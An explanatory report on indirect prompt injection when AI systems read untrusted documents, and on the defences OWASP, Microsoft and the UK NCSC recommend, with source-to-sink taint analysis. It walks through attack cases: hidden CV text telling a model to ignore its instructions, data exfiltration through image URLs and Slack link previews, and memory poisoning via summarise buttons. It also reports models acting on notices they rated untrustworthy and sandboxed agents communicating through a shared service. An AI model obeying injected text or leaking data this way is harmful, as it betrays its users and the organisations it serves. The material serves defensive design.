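# Permissions, source-to-sink analysis and human review when untrusted documents feed AI decisions

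## How a document can steer the AI system that reads it

Organisations now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read large amounts of material, including CVs, invoices, emails, web pages and research papers. The output often feeds a decision or an action. For example, a model may score an applicant or prepare a payment, and the author of the CV or invoice has an interest in the result. An *untrusted document* is any text, image or file whose author the system's owner has no reason to trust. *Indirect prompt injection* is text that someone places in material a model will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is called "indirect" because the attacker leaves the text where the system will pick it up, rather than typing it into a chatbot, and may have no access to the system.

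The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Schneier, 2026) noted that someone had tried prompt injection on a court. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. SC Media adds that reported incidents are still few, and that practitioners rank the problem so high because of the effort it takes to mitigate.

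### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. An application that uses a model assembles that sequence. It starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), adds the user's request and then, as Microsoft explains in an account of its own defences, appends the outside text. The model receives all of this as a single input. The difficulty, according to Hines, Lopez and colleagues, also at Microsoft, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), is that models work on "boundary-less streams of tokens".

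*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that prompts a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements and includes the CV in the prompt. One candidate has added hidden text to their CV, instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction, and the candidate has influenced the decision without needing access to the recruiter's system.

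Hidden text works because a person sees the rendered page, while the application usually extracts the characters stored in the file, including white letters on a white background. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) showed this with a harmless algebra quiz. Two versions looked the same on the page, but one file also contained a sixth problem that no reader could see. When asked for an answer sheet, the AI assistants Claude and Codex both solved the hidden problem, even though they noticed something odd about the document.

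An injection does not have to be hidden, though. A plain text file can carry one, as Microsoft points out, and so can an image or a sound recording if the model accepts those. Injection can also happen without an attacker. Hines and colleagues describe "accidental" injection, in which a model acts on an instruction that the document's author meant for a human reader.

Most current models use role tags, special markers that separate the system prompt, the user's words and the material that tools fetch. But the tags are part of the same input stream, and the model has only learned to give them weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal states of several models and found that they identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, whatever its tag. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the distinction into the model by rotating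 the embeddings of data (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens), so that data and instructions are represented differently from the first layer onward. Models with this change score better at separating the two, but still don't separate them every time.

The telephone network once had a similar weakness. Early exchanges sent control tones down the same line as the conversation, so hobbyists who could reproduce the tones made free long-distance calls. Engineers eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues draw this comparison and would like a separate channel for language models too, but they see no straightforward way to add one to current architectures.

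### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers who meet this problem tend to think of SQL injection. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. If a web application pastes a visitor's input directly into the text of a query, a visitor who types SQL can change the command and read or alter the whole database. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the developer writes the command in advance with blanks and the application sends the visitor's input to the database separately, as a value for a blank. The database engine then never interprets the input as an instruction.

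That remedy works because a database executes instructions but only stores or compares data. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer some instructions over others, or highlighting the data for it, tries to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because it encourages developers to wait for a complete fix when there is "a good chance" that none will arrive. This forecast is based on how current models work, and a new architecture could prove it wrong, though nobody building a system today can count on one.

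David C prefers another old idea from computer security, the *confused deputy*, which is a component that has some authority and is tricked into using it for someone who doesn't. The recruiter's model can put candidates forward for interview, and a candidate, who cannot, uses hidden text to make it do so. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check on whose behalf each request comes. A language model cannot reliably make that check because it is prone to mistake where a piece of text came from, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The designer's aim is then to make the confusion rarer and less harmful rather than to eliminate it, and where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

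### Three ways a document can mislead

The hidden instruction in the CV is the easiest kind of manipulation to recognise, because an honest applicant has no reason to write invisible commands to scoring software. A filter can search for phrases that give commands, or for extracted text that doesn't appear on the visible page.

An instruction can also be worded as ordinary business text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. Honest employees send such emails too, so whether the approval exists can't be judged from the wording. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and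 Gujral, 2025) describes an early case in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Microsoft's injection classifier missed an email worded as a normal request to its human recipient. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before anyone was known to have exploited it.

Filters can miss text that falsely claims the user's authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authority for the AI assistant that the user had never granted; in the other, it made a neutral request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test is hard, perhaps unfairly so, because the classifier sees only the email and the answer depends on what the user authorised. But a filter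 placed in front of an application often lacks that information too.

A second experiment points to a weakness in the classifiers themselves. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors, two of them from the Prompt Guard family, on instructions embedded in emails and tables. Some instructions were worded like scams. Others sounded harmless and only changed what the model would produce, for example by making it answer in another language. All three detectors confidently passed the harmless-sounding ones. Across the whole study, each detector assigned an average probability of at least 0.99 to "no attack" for the attacks it missed. Biswas traced the failure to the detectors having learned to react to harmful wording rather than to the presence of an instruction inside a document. An application that treats a low attack score as a sign of safety will therefore rate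 the missed attacks as very safe.

A document can also steer an AI system with a false factual claim that contains no instruction. A CV might list a degree that the applicant never earned, or an invoice might bill for goods that nobody delivered. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried this on the public web with an invented article that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. This is not strictly prompt injection, because the model is reading a source and using it as its owner wanted, so a product that blocked every injection would not stop it.

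Better judgement by the model gives only limited protection. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on false claims that they mostly rejected when the claims stood alone. When polished fabricated evidence was attached, the models' accuracy fell by between 44% and 83% relative to that baseline. Models may also act on documents they distrust. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models rate the credibility of 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, then asked them to act on the notices with simulated tools. The models carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases where they had just rated the notice untrustworthy. Gemini-3.6-Flash had the lowest rate, and the other four, all smaller open models, had rates of 63% or higher, so capability probably makes a difference. The user had also asked for the action, which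 pushes a model towards compliance, but 27% is still a high rate of harmful action on notices the model had already judged untrustworthy.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the model alone cannot solve part of this problem. Suppose two refund requests look identical to the system after every check it can run, but the department head approved one and the sender made up the approval for the other. Since the system has the same information about both, it must pay each with the same probability, *p*. It then pays the fraudster with probability *p* and turns away the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to one, so lowering either raises the other. The proof does not establish that every deployment contains such a pair. If the system can look up the approval in the finance department's own records, it can tell the two requests apart. The dilemma remains for claims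 that nobody can check in time.

### Defences that work on the model or its input

Developers have three main ways to make a model harder to steer. The first is to mark the untrusted text. In the best-known method, Hines and colleagues' Spotlighting, the application puts delimiters around the document, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes all of it, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything marked this way. The second is to train the model to give less weight to instructions in outside material. The third is to put a classifier such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields in front of the model to block suspicious input. Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic, meaning that they lower the chance that an attack succeeds but may miss some attacks. This is because each depends on a learned response to language, and an attacker can always reword. *The Landscape of Prompt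 Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, likewise finds that text-level defences are efficient but give no robust guarantee.

Each of the three also has weaknesses. In the original tests, Spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo from about half to a few per cent, but those tests used 2023 models and simple attacks, and Hines and colleagues admit that they do not clearly understand why it helps. They advise against plain delimiters because an attacker who learns of them can forge them. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes the effect mostly to the inserted characters breaking up the attack's tokens, and expects the method to do poorly in some languages. Training can also backfire, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment, where a Llama model specially trained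 against injection sent unauthorised replies more often than the same model without that training.

Models can also follow injections that they are able to detect. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested fifteen models on web pages that contained injections, once as detectors and once on an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model flagged that page as an attack when used as a detector. Strong detectors also rejected many harmless pages. A general warning to be careful had a similar drawback in the study by Kanaan and colleagues. It cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its completion of legitimate requests from 89% to 48%.

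A small failure rate matters more against an attacker than against accidents, because an attacker can try again. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attackers who learn from their failures should do better.

A *deterministic* safeguard is a rule that ordinary code enforces, whatever the model outputs. If an email summariser has no means of sending messages, no document can make it send one. OpenAI compares the model to a customer service agent who hands out refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the agent sometimes, so a separate system caps the refunds. The agent can still be deceived, but the cap limits how much the company loses. Similarly, the designer of a system that reads untrusted documents has to make the model harder to steer and limit what it can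 cause if someone does steer it. That work begins with finding the routes from a *source*, where an outsider's content gets in, to a *sink*, where it could do harm.

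## What OWASP, Microsoft and the UK NCSC recommend

OWASP, Microsoft and the UK's NCSC have published advice for people who build systems that read untrusted documents. All three assume that some prompt injections will succeed, so much of their advice is about limiting what a misled model can access. OWASP and Microsoft also recommend human review, which David C's post for the NCSC doesn't mention.

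### OWASP's measures against excessive agency

OWASP's lists have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents. In the 2025 edition, OWASP gave seven measures against prompt injection, including *least privilege* (giving a component only the access its task needs) and human approval for high-risk actions. OWASP developed both ideas in a separate entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. Excessive agency is a weakness that lets a model's faulty output cause damage, whether the fault came from an attacker or an ordinary mistake.

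Excessive agency usually occurs because a tool can do more than the task requires, the account behind the tool has more access than it needs, or the system carries out serious actions without anyone confirming them. OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The developer installed a ready-made plugin that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plugin that only reads mail, connecting it with read-only access, or requiring the user to review every draft and press "send".

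OWASP lists these remedies together, but they are not equally strong. The read-only plugin and the read-only connection work regardless of what the model outputs, while the review depends on the user noticing a problem in the draft.

Most of the entry's other measures also narrow access. OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command on the computer, when the application only needs to write a file. A model that recommends products should be able to read only the product table, and the database should enforce that limit. When a tool acts for a particular user, it should connect with that user's permissions. OWASP warns against the common shortcut of using a single powerful account that can open every user's files.

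The systems that receive the model's requests should also check each one against a security policy, a principle called complete mediation. If the model itself decides whether an action is allowed, misleading input may cause wrong decisions.

OWASP recommends that a person approve each high-impact action before it happens. If an application writes social media posts, for example, the developer should build the approval step into the function that publishes them. A model that has been told to skip the approval then still cannot publish without it, because publishing requires calling that function. OWASP also recommends logging, which helps staff spot unwanted actions, and a cap on how often a tool can run, which gives them time to respond. These two measures limit damage but do not prevent it.

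### What changed in the 2026 edition

Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's August 2026 edition. The recommended measures changed little, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security-testing company's comparison of the two editions. OWASP still advises builders to cut back tools, functions and permissions, to run tools with the user's own access, and to have a person approve high-impact actions. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists similar measures against prompt injection: separating untrusted input, least-privilege tools and human approval of consequential actions.

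According to Respan's summary, trusted code, not the model, should hold the credentials and the ability to change anything, with the least privilege each operation needs. Sensitive requests should then pass through a policy engine, ordinary software that applies fixed rules and rechecks each request at execution. In a refund system, for instance, the model could propose a payment, and the engine could compare the payee and amount with the original order. SC Media reports OWASP's advice that hidden context, including system prompts, should never be the only control on what a system is authorised to do.

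The larger change is that OWASP now considers it most effective to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the model's "instruction boundary" will eventually fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This boundary separates instructions the model should follow from text it should only read. The builder's job is then to limit what the model may do and where its outputs may go. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes a blunter version: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Filters and similar defences are still useful, but Citadelo notes that they are now a lower priority.

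Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the community originally thought prompt injection, like SQL injection, could largely be avoided with enough care. He now regards it as unavoidable. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement, he called for "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do. The announcement also introduced the Agent Control Standard, a donated project meant to extend OWASP's guidance towards enforcement while an agent is running.

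Some of the 2026 advice also applies to documents that mislead without giving any instructions. Under the heading of misinformation, OWASP recommends that a system separate generating a claim from acting on it, and verify the claim in between. A payment system following this advice would look for a delivery record before paying an invoice, though the check is reliable only if the record is accurate.

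Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts the principle of containment but expects the industry to misapply it. He told ReversingLabs that security teams will add more gates and approval steps, even though an agent's behaviour is generated afresh on every run and so can't be approved in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. This is a strong objection to a single sign-off before launch. It is a weaker objection to permission limits, which work without anyone predicting the agent's behaviour, or to approving a specific payment when the agent proposes it. Quick detection also comes too late when an action can't be undone.

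### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, ReversingLabs reports, it gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort into categories. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

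As a simplified example of this weighting, suppose each risk received one score out of 100 from voters and another based on incident data. A risk that scored 100 with voters and 20 on incidents would get 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. With the scores reversed, it would get 40. Incident data can therefore move a risk up or down the list, but cannot easily displace one that practitioners agree is the main danger.

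Prompt injection is the hardest case for this method, because it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP argues that the public count understates the risk because of a "defense effect", which it explains in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". A sceptic could still say that security professionals voted for the attack they talk about most.

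The explanation is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it. Good defences, a shortage of attackers or many unnoticed attacks would each produce a low count. To tell these apart, OWASP would need other evidence, such as how many attempts the defences blocked or how often attacks succeed against systems without them. Microsoft offered some independent support in July 2025, when it described indirect prompt injection as one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it. This suggests that the weakness is common and that people who look for it find it, though it does not show how often criminals use it.

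Two further reasons to expect an undercount are that the categories overlap and that some successful attacks leave little to report. The attack on the email assistant begins as prompt injection, succeeds because of excessive agency and ends in the disclosure of sensitive information, so filing it under one heading lowers the count for the others. A recruiter who interviews a candidate because of hidden text in a CV may never find out, and would have no obvious reason to report it to a vulnerability database. Neither reason shows how large the undercount is, so first place for prompt injection still rests mainly on expert judgement.

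Misinformation showed the opposite gap, with voters ranking it near the bottom and the incident data placing it near the top. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by the security-software vendor Mend.io, argues that practitioners are used to looking for attackers, while the most expensive failures on record involved no attacker. The first claim fits the voting pattern. The ranking can't support the second, because OWASP compared the number of incidents, not their cost.

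The incident data matched the voters' view of excessive agency, so the case for limiting permissions is better supported than the case for ranking prompt injection first. Those limits help whether an attacker misled the model or it made a mistake. The project leaders told readers that they could now back their containment advice with evidence. The incident records support their diagnosis by showing where harm occurs, but they don't show which safeguard would have prevented it, so the advice still needs testing.

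### Microsoft puts user consent last

In its July 2025 account, Microsoft divides its defence into preventing injections, detecting them, and preventing harm from the ones that succeed. It uses Spotlighting and carefully written system prompts for prevention, and the Prompt Shields classifier for detection. It compares the third part to ordinary software, where engineers expect some memory bugs to survive and add protections that make them hard to exploit.

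To limit harm, Microsoft first recommends restricting what the application can access. An injected instruction is dangerous largely because the application has the same permissions as its user. An organisation can label sensitive files and set a policy that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from summarising them. If the model never receives a file, an injection cannot make it reveal the contents.

Microsoft then blocks particular routes by which data could escape. In one, an attacker used text to instruct the model to include an image in its answer. The image's web address pointed to the attacker's server and had the user's private data encoded in it, so the user's browser sent the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the user clicking on anything. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw of this kind, Microsoft blocked the technique with a deterministic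 safeguard. It also blocked related routes, including certain untrusted links.

Microsoft turns to user consent last, for harms it cannot sufficiently detect or prevent in other ways. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user must approve the text and send it. Microsoft calls this pattern potentially "very effective" and acknowledges that it makes products less convenient. It gives no figures for how often users catch a bad draft.

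The image attack shows why Microsoft needs the other measures first. The data left while the answer was being displayed, so the user had no action to approve. In a variant that uses a clickable link, the user's own click sends the data to the attacker. A person's involvement protects the system only when that person can see what the action will do.

A separate, undated Microsoft design guide, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, follows much the same order. It advises builders to give an agent as few privileges as possible, grant each one only when the agent needs it, and remove it after use. It also recommends blocking risky sequences of tool calls and isolating untrusted content so that it cannot influence important planning. It describes checking risky actions with the user as "the last line of defense". Microsoft warns that all these layers add complexity and delay, and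 that the probabilistic ones will sometimes block legitimate work.

Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, and its two main examples are stolen data and actions the user did not intend. A CV containing injected instructions that raise its score does not clearly fit either example, because no data leaves the company and the recruiter did ask for a score. Microsoft does not rule such cases out, but access controls and blocked links would do little to stop them.

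### The NCSC's advice on privileges and unsuitable uses

Writing for the NCSC, David C asks designers to consider the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. An injection could do the same damage, since anyone who can steer the model can potentially use those tools. David C therefore prioritises deterministic limits on the system's actions over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

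David C takes a simple rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An organisation would not let a stranger use its privileged tools, so a model reading a stranger's email should not have access to them either.

The rule is easy to apply to an email assistant but much harder to apply to the recruiter's system. An applicant may submit a CV but has no right to decide who gets an interview. Taken literally, the rule means that a model that has read the CV should not decide either. The recruiter would have to leave the decision to someone or something the applicant's text cannot control, or else not use a language model at all, an option David C raises. OWASP's 2025 entry and Microsoft's guidance do not present that last option as directly.

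David C also recommends keeping detailed logs, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword their injections. Buyers are also advised to distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection. The managers responsible for the risk need to understand that no product will remove it.

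David C aligns these steps with ETSI TS 104 223, a specification from the European standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. None of the steps requires a person to approve the model's actions. The post is one technical director's advice on one type of attack, so this omission is weak evidence of the NCSC's wider view. Still, a builder who followed only the post would have limits, logs and a reason to reject some projects, but no review step.

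### Where the advice agrees and what it leaves open

| Body | Limits on access and action | Role of human review | Other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Minimise tools, functions and permissions; have the receiving system check every request | A person approves high-impact actions | Log activity and limit how often tools run |
| Microsoft | Restrict access to data, then block known routes for stealing it | The user consents where other measures leave a risk | Mark untrusted text and screen it for attacks |
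| David C for the NCSC | Reduce the model's privileges to those of the text's author | Not among the recommended steps | Avoid language models where the remaining risk is intolerable |

All three bodies want ordinary software to enforce the important limits, so that safety does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that when an agent can access only a single record, fooling it produces "a log entry" rather than a breach. This practical argument for enforced limits is persuasive for stolen data, where the harm grows with the number of records, but less reassuring when the one record is a large payment or a hiring decision.

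OWASP and Microsoft differ on human review in a way that is likely to affect how much a builder expects from it. OWASP lists approval among the measures that prevent excessive agency, alongside limits enforced by software. Microsoft treats consent as a way to cover what those limits miss, which better reflects that people can overlook things. Microsoft also makes the user the reviewer, which makes sense when the user would suffer from a bad email or a leaked file. In hiring, the user is the recruiter, but a manipulated score may do most harm to another applicant, who never sees the request for approval.

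OWASP's 2025 entry, Microsoft's two documents and David C's post do not state what a human reviewer must see, how long the check should take or what share of manipulated actions it should catch. Under OWASP's wording, approving hundreds of payments a day with a single click each counts as human review, just as comparing each invoice with the delivery record does. The guidance is also loose about which actions require review. OWASP's examples of high-impact actions are deleting documents and publishing posts, and Citadelo's checklist adds sending, paying, deploying code and changing permissions, but neither mentions scoring a person.

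## Tracing paths from untrusted content to sensitive outputs

To limit what a misled model can do, a builder first needs to know which outsiders' text can reach which outputs. *Source-to-sink analysis* means tracing every path from a source (untrusted content) to a sink (a sensitive output), then deciding where to cut or guard each one. Security researchers developed the method for ordinary programs, and it needs some changes to work for language models.

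### Origins in program analysis

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described mathematically where information in a computer system may go. Each file or variable belongs to a security class, and a policy states which classes may flow into which others, written A → B. An operator, ⊕, combines classes. A program that computes a value from *a* and *b* may store it in *c* only if

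*a* ⊕ *b* → *c*

where each letter stands for the class of that item. If a calculation draws on a medical record and a financial record, for example, the result may go only into a file with clearance for both. The classes form a lattice, which means that any two of them have a single lowest class into which both may flow.

Denning also separated explicit flows, in which a program copies a value or computes with it, from implicit flows, in which the value only affects what the program does. One example of an implicit flow is the instruction "if *a* is 0, set *b* to 0", where *b* starts as a nonzero number. Anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was 0, even if the instruction didn't change *b*.

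Denning's examples are about secrecy. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by K. J. Biba for the US Air Force, applied similar reasoning to integrity, the protection of information against improper changes. His example is a database of transport routes. Many programs can safely read it, but very few should be able to change it, because military logistics depend on it in an emergency. Biba compares an indirect attack to poison hidden in someone's food. Stopping one requires knowing "the ultimate source and transfer path" of whatever the system reads.

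One of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least trustworthy item it has read:

new level = min(current level, level of the item read)

The program may then change only items at or below its new level. David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the text's author is much the same idea. Biba also saw that because the level can only fall, a program that reads one lower-level file may lose the ability to change items it needs, and must be restarted to regain it.

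*Taint tracking* is a practical way to do this. It attaches a label (the taint) that follows data from an untrusted source. The programming language Perl has a taint mode that marks everything from outside the program, such as typed input and file contents, along with any value computed from it. If a marked value reaches a command that changes files or starts another program, Perl stops with an error. The programmer can remove the mark by matching the value against a pattern, such as one that permits only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. Security engineers call this step a sanitiser. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes an untested design that applies the same arrangement to AI agents.

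Perl's version doesn't check whether the programmer's pattern is sensible, so a pattern that matches anything removes the mark from any value. It also ignores implicit flows through conditions, so if a marked value determines which of two clean values the program picks, the result carries no mark.

### Why a language model is harder to trace through

An analyst can trace a value through a program by reading the code, but no code specifies how a language model uses a particular sentence. Any part of the model's input may affect any part of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, the only safe assumption is that an output carries the labels of everything the model read.

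If an assistant reads ninety-nine trusted files and one stranger's email, a cautious labeling rule marks everything it writes afterwards as untrusted. The label then spreads to any other part of the system that reads this output, until almost everything has it and it no longer helps anyone decide what to block. Researchers now call this label explosion or label creep, and it is the same effect as the falling integrity level in Biba's model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses the cautious rule in its own software but acknowledges that it "may be overly conservative".

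The rule is right most of the time. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 families of repositories. Roughly seven in eight inputs visibly affected the output. The other 12% to 14% did not, because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request.

Xu and colleagues built a tool that examines a model's attention to find inputs that have no effect on the output. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. The researchers proved that in a transformer, the standard design for language models, a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. But attention is an unreliable measure of influence, because a model can attend heavily to text it doesn't use and only slightly to text that determines its answer. The tool therefore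 estimates which inputs have no effect, using a threshold that the user sets. At a setting that missed about 1% of real flows, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them, and no attack got past the policy that relied on the labels.

That is a useful gain, but the 1% figure depends on new inputs resembling the ones Xu and colleagues used to calibrate the tool. Attackers have a strong incentive to write inputs that don't, so the figure is less reliable for hostile documents than for ordinary ones.

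Implicit flows, which Perl can mostly ignore, are central here. An email marked "urgent" may lead an agent to use a different tool, although no word of the email appears in the resulting command. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) look for this influence by replacing the suspect text with neutral text and asking whether the agent would still have acted. Their software found 93.5% of the source-to-sink paths in 400 scenarios they built for the purpose. It analyzes logs after the event, so it can help developers discover paths but can't block an attack in progress. Tests that remove text can also miss repeated content. Xu and colleagues show that if the prompt contains the same content twice, removing one copy may change nothing, even though the content determined the answer. An attacker could exploit this by repeating a claim in an invoice and its covering email.

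Models also lack a reliable cleaning step. Pattern matching can confirm that a file name contains only harmless characters, but not that a paragraph of English won't steer a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that text which passes every validity check may still carry hostile instructions. Summarising the text doesn't clean it either. In one scenario that Cai and colleagues built, a web page contains hidden instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, reworded in an analyst's style. The memo then reveals the patient's cancer treatment in words that a search for the original text would miss. Reducing a document to a number or a yes-or-no answer removes any instructions, but the document's author may still have chosen that number or answer.

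### How OpenAI applied the method to agents

Researchers were writing source-and-sink rules for agents by 2024. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) proposed software that checks an agent's history before each action and raises an error if, for example, the agent has read an email and now wants to run code. In one of the paper's cases, a builder could easily overlook the sink. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback from a spreadsheet and send them the summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task looks internal, but Slack automatically opens links to preview them. A customer can therefore write feedback that instructs the agent to add a link containing the spreadsheet's contents, which Slack sends to the customer's server when it opens the link, much as the image did in the attack that Microsoft blocked. Balunović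 and colleagues demonstrated the flaw in two widely used systems, whose providers fixed it.

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI described using source-sink analysis for ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source and a sink, and OpenAI describes a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In OpenAI's example, an email posing as a follow-up about a company restructuring asks for an employee's name and address. The email says the reader's AI assistant has full authority to submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

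The email is the source and the submission is the sink. An assistant that handles email has to read strangers' messages, so OpenAI put a safeguard called Safe Url at the sink. It checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and looks for another way to do the task. OpenAI says most attacks of this kind that it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses.

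OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) extends the approach to companies that deploy their own agents. It tells them to trace the path from untrusted context to a requested action, then identify an independent boundary that limits the effect. Independence matters because a check that relies on the same document or the same misled model adds little.

### Carrying out the analysis

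The builder first groups sources by who can write to them, because where the organisation stores data is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. The feedback spreadsheet was an internal file, but any customer could add a row. A supplier's name in a company database may be whatever the supplier typed into a form. *Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests treating retrieved documents as "semi-trusted", which is probably too coarse, because one document store can hold both the finance director's policy and a stranger's attachment.

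The list of sinks should include scores and recommendations as well as actions. Cai and colleagues define a sink as a tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect, such as sending an email or running code. Taken literally, that definition excludes the recruiter's CV score, because the model produces it without calling a tool. The score belongs on the list because a candidate who controls it may get an interview that another applicant deserved.

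Next, the builder traces how text from each source could reach each sink. The path may run through a search index, a summary, a saved note or another agent. The builder should assume that whatever a model reads influences its output. Shared services can also form paths. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal testing in which agents, placed in separate sandboxes to isolate them, communicated through a service for downloading software packages. No outside attacker took part, but the incident shows that any place where one process can write and another can read may form a path.

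The builder then rates each sink by how much harm it could do and whether that harm could be reversed. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, uses a coding agent as an example. A programmer can undo the agent's bad edit to a file through the version history, but restoring files doesn't help if the agent uploads a secret key, because "disclosure has no undo". The slides therefore recommend letting the agent edit freely while blocking its network access except to approved addresses. OpenAI's August guide also includes the question of which outcomes would be difficult to detect. A manipulated score gets a higher rating on that basis, because it can look exactly like an honest one.

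Finally, the builder chooses where to act. Sometimes the builder can remove the source, for example by accepting invoices only from registered suppliers, or break the connection between source and sink. Otherwise, the builder guards the sink. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which also saves work. Six sources and five sinks could produce thirty paths, but one sound check on payments covers all six that end in a payment, including any the builder failed to trace.

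### Memory as a delayed source

Some paths take weeks to complete, because many assistants now save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. In 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to write to this memory through the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Such a button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompts Microsoft found asked for a summary and then told the assistant to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source. In links taken from email traffic over 60 days, Microsoft identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Free tools for making the links were available online.

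Microsoft illustrates the danger with an imaginary finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud-computing suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company it was told to remember, and the finance chief's firm signs a contract worth millions. The path runs from the web page through the link and the saved memory to the recommendation.

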